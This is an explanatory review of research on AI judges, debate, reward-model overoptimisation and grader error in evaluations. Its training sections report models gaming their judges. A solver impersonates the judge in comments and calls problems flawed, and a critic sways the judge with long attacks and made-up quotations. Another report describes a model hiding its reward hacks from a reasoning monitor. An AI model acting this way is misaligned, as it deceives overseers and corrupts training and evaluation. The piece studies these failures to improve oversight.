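A judge has *reliability* if it repeats its verdicts and *validity* if they are right. A judge that always picks the first of two answers is perfectly reliable as long as their order stays the same. But if the better answer is equally likely to come first or second, this judge is right half the time.

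In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 AI models as judges, using about 541,000 judgements, and found two that were highly consistent but favoured answers in one position. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for reliability, where 1 means a judge always agrees with itself. The researchers showed it each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each position half the time, but Qwen chose one position about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 for reliability and chose one position about 62% of the time. Other judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, had almost no such bias, but some newer models did. GPT-5.4 chose one position 58% of the time, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so 59% of the time.

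Swapping the order of the answers exposed Qwen's problem, which repeating the question wouldn't have done. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests models on 502 two-choice questions about research and engineering, and gives credit for a question only if the model answers correctly in both orders. A model that always picks the first option therefore scores zero, and one that guesses at random each time scores 25% on average.

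AI judges now show less of the preference for longer answers that worried researchers in 2023. Norman and colleagues tested 21 models and found almost no correlation (below 0.011 for every model) between the difference in two answers' lengths and the judge's choice. They used a single set of judging instructions and switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so length could still matter when a rubric rewards thoroughness or a judge reasons before choosing.

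Norman and colleagues also warn against validating a judge by how often it agrees with people, since two raters who guess will sometimes agree. They prefer Cohen's κ, which corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons labeled by human experts, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts 84.9% of the time but had a κ of only 0.51. The warning is sound, but chance agreement can't explain the whole gap. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at one third, and at that rate 84.9% agreement corresponds to a κ of about 0.77. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because the 84.9% leaves out pairs that the experts rated equal and κ apparently includes them.

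A judge can also be valid for one purpose and not another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest κ of the 21 models on MT-Bench, where the labels record which answer experts preferred. It had the second-lowest κ on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is correct. Its MT-Bench result would have been a bad reason to use it to reward correct answers.

### People who know that the AI is usually right

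The order of two answers is a fairly crude influence on a judge. People checking an AI system's work face a subtler influence, because they usually see the system's answer first and know it is often right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well people judge in this position. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what a person already believes.

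Earlier results had been encouraging. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. They suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model helped. In the AAAI version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 399 of those attempts, all on factual questions. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and they did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest.

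This strategy can beat the model without anyone evaluating its arguments. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers, and the model is right 70% of the time on those questions and on the others. Together they score

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.79

But if the model already knows everything the person knows, the pair scores no better than the model. The message counts are weak evidence that people did this, because people probably talk longer about questions they find difficult. The explanation also doesn't cover the other half of Bowman's experiment, in which participants answered questions about long stories they had no time to read. They couldn't have known those answers beforehand, but they still beat the model.

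For their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few participants could answer unaided. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. A GPT-3.5 model answered exactly three of the four correctly. Participants' initial guesses were right 55% of the time. After chatting with the model, they were right 71% of the time, significantly worse than the 75% they would have scored by always copying its answer.

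Before the chat, half the participants read an argument from the model for each answer. Their final accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But on the questions where the model's own answer was wrong, those who had read both arguments were right more often than the others. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. Reading both arguments also made people trust the model less in general, and since it was right three times out of four, the probabilities they gave for their answers were less accurate overall.

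In 72 conversations, the participant reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model had switched to supporting the right answer. In another 40, the participant drew out a contradiction or pieced the answer together from several replies. If a model were consistently wrong, its replies would contain no contradictions to find.

The second experiment gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they gave an initial view, read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI. They knew that the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The group with the list was right 73% of the time and the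 group without it 74%. Copying GPT-4 would again have scored 75%. The list was not very good. On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the list's suggestions would point a non-expert towards the right answer.

On average, the freelancers became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. One of them explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". But an answer can be wrong while most of what it says is true, so confirming a few of its claims is weak evidence that it is right. Someone who weighed the evidence correctly would sometimes become more confident in a wrong answer, but across many wrong answers their confidence should fall on average, unless the web is misleading on the same questions. The freelancers' confidence did rise less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right.

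Seeing the same answer may also have made people's mistakes more alike. Scores in the group that saw only GPT-4's answer had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Recchia and colleagues also hired ten people to do the research without any AI, and their scores averaged 73% with a standard deviation of 12 points. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to draw a firm conclusion, but we would expect this pattern if the people who saw GPT-4's answers mostly deferred to them. If so, averaging their verdicts would reproduce GPT-4's mistakes.

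Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusion to the simple kinds of help they tested, on two-option questions with non-expert judges. They didn't test multi-turn debate.

### Debates before people and before models

In the first experiments on debates with human judges, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer questions about long texts. Results improved when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, with debate beating consultancy in experiments by Julian Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024. As *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out, the advantage shrinks when the judge can see the text too, so debate may have helped partly by giving the judge quotations. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues also tested debate in mathematics, coding and logic, with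 weaker models judging stronger ones, and found smaller gains over consultancy.

An accurate verdict after a debate doesn't show that the debate helped, because the judge may have known the answer already. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) therefore asked each judge for an answer and a confidence rating before and after the debate. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. One pair concerned whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. About half the human judges started with the right general belief about the topic, such as whether supersonic airliners had ever existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then each argued for one of the statements, in three turns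 of at most 100 words.

Among people who judged a debate alone, the share choosing the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who questioned a single AI consultant instead, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their confidence increased. The gain from debate is statistically significant, but it started below the 50% expected from guessing. Debate could raise the share to 50% just by making misinformed people unsure, so part of the gain may come from people dropping a false belief rather than recognising the true statement. Another group answered a question about a related subtopic after the debate, and 58.4% were correct, which is slightly higher than 57.6% but not significantly better than guessing.

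People's confidence after reading a debate was some guide to their accuracy. In the pooled results, 61.3% of their verdicts were right, rising to 74% for verdicts with a confidence rating of 75 or more out of 100. This may not hold in other settings, since the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment also became more confident when their answers were wrong.

The AI judges gave mixed results. When Carro and colleagues simply asked for an answer before and after the debate, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. The evidence for both changes is thin, since the rise was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044) and the fall was not significant (p = 0.068). GPT-4o and two Gemini models showed no significant change. The clearest result was for a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, which dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%.

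GPT-5.2 was right more often before the debate than people were after it, probably because the facts were in its training data. So these results don't make people the better judges of these questions. Comparing answers before and after the debate shows who improved, and people had far more room to improve.

Carro and colleagues also tried giving AI judges a false belief by describing it in the judges' instructions. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 worse, from 13.1% to 8.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to abandon it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that stuck to the false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

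The researchers wrote all the statements, and no expert on the topics verified them. If one of the "true" statements is false, a judge who switched from the researchers' answer to the right one counts as misled by the debate.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* avoids this problem by using tasks that a program can check: 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. A stronger model proposes a solution, a critic based on the same model agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison case, there is no critic, and the proposer argues for its own solution. This baseline is harder to beat than those in earlier consultancy experiments, which often made the proposer defend an answer it would reject.

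Plain accuracy would flatter a lazy judge here. If 70% of the solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is 70% accurate. The experimenters therefore used a score called macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", it combines precision P (how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict) with recall R (how many of the cases deserving that verdict receive it):

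F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. The judge that approves everything gets 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

Debate improved the judge's score in three of the five model pairings. For transcripts where the judge's verdict was right, the table also shows how often it worked through the problem itself instead of summarising what the debaters had said.

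| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in the judge's score, in points | Judge worked through the problem: consultancy, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the prompt | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4, not significant | 82%, 31% |
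| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2, not significant | 67%, 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other two, it was about equally good, so it had little to add. The judges in those two pairings also checked less themselves once they had a critic, and reported its objection instead of testing it.

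Recursive reward modelling relies on evaluation being easier than production, and in a sense it was easier in all five pairings. Models that solved 60% to 74% of the problems could classify 76% to 91% of solutions correctly. Yet debate failed to help in two of the five pairings. For debate to help, the critic has to be better at checking solutions than its judge is, not just better at checking than at solving.

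Where debate worked, it mainly reduced *false passes*, in which the judge accepts a wrong solution. The false-pass rate was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than with consultancy, while the rate of false fails was about the same. Reducing false passes is useful for training because a false pass rewards faulty work. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in the successful pairings.

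Five pairings are little evidence for a rule, and the three successful ones were also the most capable, so some other advantage of strong models could explain the difference. In both failures, the critic was no better than the judge and the judge stopped checking, so it is also unclear which part of the condition matters more. The paper recommends that developers measure the gap between critic and judge before relying on debate. This is good advice for programming, but measuring the gap requires knowing which solutions are correct, and for a fuzzy task a developer would have to get those answers from another judge.

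### What an expert's label proves

Choosing between research proposals is a fuzzy task of this kind. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could predict which AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal was scored separately by four researchers, who then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

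At first, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, another shared that preference only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that a researcher held with "strong" confidence after the discussion. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept the 92 pairs where a strongly confident researcher scored the proposals at least two points apart, and used that researcher's preference as the correct answer. They estimate that other researchers agree with these answers 77% of the time. A more conventional calculation gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs.

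The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the label on 60% of the pairs. The other 18 models all scored within the range expected from guessing. With 92 pairs, a guesser would usually score between 40% and 60%, and the best of 19 guessers would be expected to score about 60%. Fable's result may still be more than luck, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and there was a similar rise with effort when it scored the proposals one at a time.

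Fable also seems to have made a systematic error. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that combined proposals from different prompts, but on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same prompt. Models tended to favour the proposal that answered the prompt more closely, although they were instructed not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

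*TASTE*'s comparison of models with researchers isn't quite even. A commenter on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the researchers had discussed their judgements and the models hadn't. The author who replied accepted that it might be fairer to say models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked first. Another commenter calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and doubted that this was long enough for a considered opinion.

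Baig and colleagues chose the pairs using one researcher's confidence and scores, not the other researchers' agreement, so the 77% figure isn't circular. But, as with the NeurIPS committees, agreement doesn't show that the judges chose well. If AI safety researchers share a mistaken idea about which methods will work, they can agree on the wrong proposal, and a model that picked the right one would lose marks.

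Based on the recorded discussions, Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of the disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal, an error that a second reading or a conversation can remove. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. At least one researcher must be wrong in such cases, but talking may not reveal which. In another 21%, the researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, and there may have been no mistake. The final label doesn't distinguish between these cases.

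*TastyBench*, another benchmark for research judgement, ranks papers by how quickly they gain citations instead of using expert labels. Citations provide evidence from after the research was done, but they also reflect researchers' opinions and can follow fashion. Carrying out both proposals in a pair and comparing the findings would test the experts' preferences more directly.

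## What training does to a judge's mistakes

Norman, Recchia, Baig and their colleagues tested judges on work that did not come from a model trained on those judges' ratings. Training makes whatever the judge rates highly more common, including the wrong answers it accepts, so a mistake that is rare in a test can come to dominate a training run.

Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer to maths questions:

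| Kind of answer | Share at the start | How often the judge passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 90% |
| Ordinary mistake | 39.9% | 20% |
| Wrong, but written in a way that fools the judge | 0.1% | 99% |

At the start, this judge is right 86% of the time. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its pass rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. After five rounds, ordinary mistakes have almost disappeared and 99.7% of answers are correct. But the ratio of trick answers to correct ones grows by 10% every round (0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1). Trick answers start out 600 times rarer than correct ones and become equally common after about 67 rounds. After 100 rounds, only 4% of answers are correct, and the judge is right about 5% of the time, although it hasn't changed. The average reward has risen throughout, from 0.62 to 0.99.

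False passes do more damage in training than false fails. A false fail makes a good answer rarer, which slows learning, but repeatedly passing the same kind of wrong answer trains the model to produce it. If the judge passed wrong answers at random, no particular kind would gain much, so reward hacking depends mainly on systematic errors.

### The overoptimisation law

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so a large reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, selected answers that the smaller models scored highly, and then scored those answers with the gold model.

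Their simplest method of selection was *best-of-n*, in which a language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. A larger n means more pressure on the reward model. To measure this pressure they used the *KL divergence*, which is a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from what the starting model would usually write. For best-of-n it is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

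with natural logarithms. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold model's score, which counts as the true reward, followed

true reward = d(α − βd)

The starting model's average true reward is zero. The number α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how fast the gains wear off. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true reward is 1.6 at d = 2, peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, and returns to zero at d = 10. By then the selected answers are no better on average than the starting model's, although the small reward model scores them higher than at any smaller d.

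No one could reach those values with best-of-n, since d = 5 would require about 200 billion answers to each prompt. If β were 0.2, the peak would come at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they tested it up to 60,000, where d is about 3.2. A slightly different formula, d(α − β log d), fitted better for reinforcement learning.

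Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers that are unlike anything in the small reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the model might learn that length is good, and selection would then keep favouring longer answers well after extra length stopped helping. Random noise in the model's scores can't easily explain the fall. If each score were the true reward plus well-behaved, independent noise, picking the highest score would partly mean picking lucky noise, but the true reward would still rise, only more slowly than the score.

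Larger reward models and more labels reduced the problem. A penalty on moving away from the starting model, like the one Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, did not help much. It had about the same effect on the true reward as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, so these methods have the same problem.

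How much optimisation a reward model can bear depends on how many comparisons it learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove in a simplified model that the gain in true reward is at most

σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, σ is how much true reward varies between answers, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this ceiling and may do harm. More data raises the ceiling slowly. If p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only about 37%. In experiments over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true judge, the best true reward grew roughly as the formula predicts. It did so even when the researchers added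 random noise that changed a third of the labels, as we would expect of errors that average out.

In these experiments the gold model is right by definition, so the law describes only the gap between a reward model and the final judge it imitates. RLHF has a second gap, between what the rater prefers and what is actually good. Gao and colleagues point to a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. A reward model that predicted those raters' preferences perfectly would still have rewarded this behavior, because the raters were fooled.

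### Debate as a training method

To see how training affects the final judge's mistakes, researchers need tasks with known answers that they keep out of training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used competition-style maths problems for this at Google DeepMind. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. Training never updated the judge, which could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that and soon surpassed it.

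Kenton and colleagues compared three main ways of giving rewards:

- **Single player.** A solver writes a solution, and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct. The judge votes eight times, and the solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour.
- **Debate.** A critic reads the solution and responds before the judge votes. If the solver's reward is r, the critic's is 1 − r. The same model plays both parts and learns from both.
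- **True answers.** A program compares the solver's final answer with an answer key. This shows roughly how well the solver could do with a reliable judge.

They tracked the judge with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which compares its verdicts with the truth:

( RP × RF − FP × FF ) / √( (RP + FP)(RP + FF)(RF + FP)(RF + FF) )

RP and RF are the numbers of solutions the judge rightly passes and rightly fails, and FP and FF are the numbers of false passes and false fails. A score of 1 means the judge is always right, and 0 means its verdicts carry no information, as when it passes good and bad solutions at the same rate.

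In single-player training the judge's coefficient fell steadily. The solver's reward kept going up while its accuracy rose, peaked and then declined. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling. On held-out problems, the peak accuracies were 72.6% for the single player, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for training on true answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap that the weak judge had left:

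(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45

The 45% represents a difference of only two percentage points. Its denominator also depends on a single run with true answers, compared with three single-player runs and four debate runs. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but note this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

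Debate's stability matters more than its higher peak accuracy. Kenton and colleagues could find the single player's peak because they had the correct answers. A developer training on a fuzzy task would see only the rising reward, and would probably keep training after accuracy had started to fall. Debate took longer to reach its peak, however, and only half of each batch of training data went to improving the solver's solutions.

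The single player learned crude tricks. It inserted comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic, and it declared some problems to be flawed. The impersonation appeared about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always when it was 60% complete. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. These tricks seem to have carried over easily to new problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same from one question to the next, while solving each maths problem takes something more specific. If so, a model could learn to fool the judge everywhere from a fairly small number of questions on which the judge is easy to fool.

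Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the solver to set out numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and eventually made the hacking worse. Showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better sped up the hacking, because the judge chose for reasons other than correctness. This is a bad sign for RLHF, where raters also usually compare answers, although people may be harder to fool this way.

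### The critic hacks the judge too

The debate results depend on limiting the critic's message to 50 to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won on almost every problem, because length swayed the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. Norman and colleagues had found almost no preference for length in 21 AI judges, but they tested ordinary pairs of answers, not attacks from a critic rewarded for persuading the judge.

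Even with the limit, the critic was not very honest. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions and to criticise only real flaws. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it quibbled about the wording of problems with or without these instructions. Training also led the solver to ignore instructions, with a more welcome result. When Kenton and colleagues told it to give wrong answers, it learned to solve the problems instead, presumably because that was an easier way to win.

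Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't mind a critic that lies, because users would see only the solver's first answer and the critic is there to challenge it. They are less happy that the critic wrote in capital letters and demanded that the judge find a catastrophic flaw. They recognise that a word limit strict enough to prevent this could also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

An extra turn can help when the judge is particularly weak. Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. The single player hacked this weaker judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further. With the reply, accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate with the normal judge. The critic often made up quotations from the solution, so the reply at least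 gave the solver a chance to object.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless developers add something to prevent it. They cite as evidence that every single-player setup they tried ended in hacking. But the program that checked answers against the key was also a fixed source of reward, and training on it produced the most accurate solver. That program could still reward a correct answer reached by bad reasoning, but the hypothesis is more convincing for judges that have to evaluate persuasive text.

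An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), reported that training debaters helps the judge. Its debaters argued for assigned answers to reading-comprehension questions, and half of the assigned answers were wrong. Kenton and colleagues instead let the solver choose its own answer and asked whether the solver became better at maths.

Lennie Wells and colleagues ran a closer equivalent in 2026, with less encouraging results for the judge. Their solver became more accurate, but their critic learned to raise spurious objections to correct solutions, and the judge increasingly rejected those solutions. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the difficulty of the task. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of their problems and tell good solutions from bad, so they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens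 (short pieces of text) to leave room for improvement. A critic that can already spot most real flaws can presumably improve mainly by becoming more persuasive.

This explanation is plausible, but Kenton and colleagues didn't isolate it, since they also used more capable models and updated all of the model's parameters. Their word limit may matter just as much, because their own critic dominated the game without one. The two results are also more alike than they look, since both groups found that critics learn to sway the judge but that the solver improves anyway. A dishonest critic mostly causes false fails, and training still favors correct solutions as long as they win more often than wrong ones.

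### How much harm a few wrong verdicts can do

A critic can't help if the judge rejects a good argument. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) ask how many wrong answers a limited number of bad verdicts might cause a learner to give. They study *online learning*, in which a learner answers questions one at a time and gets feedback after each. The feedback is ordinarily the correct answer, but in their model of debate the learner sees only the judge's verdict on an exchange of arguments and is never told directly whether its answer was right. It also doesn't know in advance which arguments the judge will accept.

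Let d be the number of mistakes the best learner may have to make when the judge follows its own rule without error. Lechner and colleagues prove that, for every d, there are problems on which up to k corrupted verdicts force any learner to make on the order of d × k mistakes. In ordinary online learning, the total is only about k plus smaller terms.

A version of the proof with d = 5 shows where the multiplication comes from. Every round has the same yes-or-no question. There are 20 possible arguments, and each debate can include two of them. If the true answer is no, the judge answers no whichever arguments are presented. If it is yes, exactly one of the 20 arguments convinces the judge, but the learner doesn't know which.

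With an error-free judge, the learner can try all 20 arguments in ten debates. If it alternates between answering yes and no while it searches, it gives five wrong answers and then knows the truth. Now suppose an adversary changes the judge's yes to a no the first 100 times the convincing argument comes up. The learner then has to try every argument 101 times before it can rule out a yes. That takes 1,010 debates, and a learner that keeps alternating will be wrong in 505 of them. A cleverer learner can reduce that number somewhat, but it will still grow in proportion to d × k.

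In ordinary online learning, the same 100 corruptions would cause about 100 mistakes, plus terms on the order of √(kd) ≈ 22 and d = 5. Every honest round reveals a correct answer, so correct answers soon outnumber false ones. In the debate example, almost every verdict is "no" whichever answer is true, so the adversary only has to corrupt the rare verdicts that would distinguish the two cases.

Lechner and colleagues also give a method that never does much worse than this, with at most 16 × k × d mistakes on average. It runs 4k copies of the best learner for an error-free judge and answers by majority vote. Each verdict goes to one copy, chosen at random, so k bad verdicts can affect at most k of the 4k copies. But each copy learns slowly because it sees only a small part of the feedback.

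The adversary in the main proof sees the arguments before deciding whether to corrupt a verdict. An ordinary judge's random errors wouldn't be targeted this way. If the judge in the example missed the convincing argument 5% of the time at random, trying every argument twice would nearly always be enough. But random errors can still be harmful, as in another problem Lechner and colleagues describe. With an error-free judge, the learner in that problem makes fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long it continues. When the learner picks arguments at random, the judge's verdict matches the truth three quarters of the time. If a randomly chosen third of the verdicts are always wrong, the match falls to 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, and the learner can't learn anything from the verdicts.

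It is unclear how close real training comes to these examples. Nobody chooses an AI judge's mistakes to mislead the learner, but the mistakes aren't random either, and training makes the situations in which they occur more common. Still, Kenton and colleagues' solver improved even though its judge made mistakes throughout, so maths problems are evidently not the worst case. The theorem limits the number of bad verdicts to k, however, while a judge with a systematic error can repeat it indefinitely. If the judge always rejected the one convincing argument, more repetition would not help the learner find it.

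Lechner and colleagues proved the bound for debaters who cooperate to learn the truth, so cooperation can't avoid it. They also constructed a case in which cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, while competing debaters who each use a strategy with the best worst-case guarantee can be wrong half the time. This is a reason to study cooperative training, but it is weak evidence about language models, which don't learn by calculating worst-case strategies.

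### Training on a model's written reasoning

Developers may be tempted to penalise a model when its reasoning openly mentions a shortcut. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage on the effects of such pressure from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). To estimate what happens when a model's written reasoning influences its reward, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model.

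During the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. At the start, the model did not mention 11.2% of its hacks, and by the end this had risen to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, of which the model mentioned 89, there were 126 by the end, of which it mentioned 80. Someone who monitored the run by counting suspicious words would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half.

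In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra hacking, because hacking often increases during training anyway. At the end of the first run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks, so a person reading the reasoning could have caught most of them.

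## When the answer key or the grader of a test is wrong

A final judge's mistakes also distort capability evaluations. A wrong score matters even if nobody trains on it, because developers use scores to assess what a system can do and decide whether to release it.

### How a grader's errors change a score

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 400 right. Its grader passes 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. That makes 380 right answers and 60 wrong ones, so the reported score is 44% when the true figure is 40%. In general, if p is the share of answers that are right,

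observed pass rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of right answers that the grader passes. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that it passes. Solving for p gives

p = (observed pass rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If the observed rate is 44% and the TPR is 0.95, p is 0.34 / 0.85 = 40% with an FPR of 0.10 and 0.39 / 0.90 ≈ 43% with an FPR of 0.05. A developer who doesn't know which FPR applies can't determine which value of p is right by adding questions.

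A grader that accepts 95% of right answers (TPR 0.95) and 10% of wrong ones (FPR 0.10) gives a score of 95% to a model that is always right and 10% to one that is always wrong. Its two kinds of mistake cancel out only when the model is right two thirds of the time. The score is too high for models less accurate than that and too low for more accurate ones.

The grader's error rates may also differ between models. A model trained against this grader may have learned to write wrong answers that pass. Suppose the grader passes 20% of that model's wrong answers. The same observed score of 44% then corresponds to a true accuracy of 32%, so two models with identical scores could differ by eight points in true accuracy.

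### When a developer knows the error rates only roughly

To use the formula, a developer has to know how often the grader is wrong. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) propose a way to estimate how often a model fails using only upper and lower limits on the share of real failures that the grader flags and the share of acceptable answers that it flags by mistake.

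People and an AI judge first label the same small set of answers, and the judge then labels a much larger set alone. The small set gives a plausible range for each of two rates: how often the judge flags real failures, and how often it flags acceptable answers. For example, if people identify 40 failures and the judge flags 34 of them, the method takes the first rate to be between about 0.77 and 0.90. The method then searches for the failure rate and the two judge rates that make all the labels most probable, while keeping both judge rates within their ranges. Without these limits, a search based on few human labels can produce implausible error rates.

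In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all answers alike. A version that groups the answers by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The typical error fell by less, at most about 5% and 16%.

Wrong limits can do a lot of harm. Suppose a model fails 5% of the time, and the judge flags 90% of the failures and 10% of the acceptable answers. It will flag 14% of all answers. If the developer insists that it flags only 5% of acceptable answers, the judge's labels imply a failure rate of

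(0.14 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 10.6%

which is more than double the truth. The human labels pull the estimate back somewhat, but Shen and colleagues prove that fixed wrong values leave a bias that doesn't disappear as the data grow. The estimate just becomes more precise around the wrong number. With little data, slightly wrong values can still be better than no constraint because they remove more noise than they add bias.

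When failures are rare, the rate of false flags is the most important rate to get right. If 500 of 10,000 answers are failures, an error of one percentage point in that rate changes the expected number of flags by 95, while the same error in the rate of catching real failures changes it by 5.

### Why most of a good judge's flags can be false

The company MagicSchool uses AI judges to look for rare failures in its software for schools, such as a chatbot that makes a false claim or mishandles a student's crisis. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 of these judges on 2,482 invented cases. The judges raised 4,002 flags, but only 24 (0.6%) were correct.

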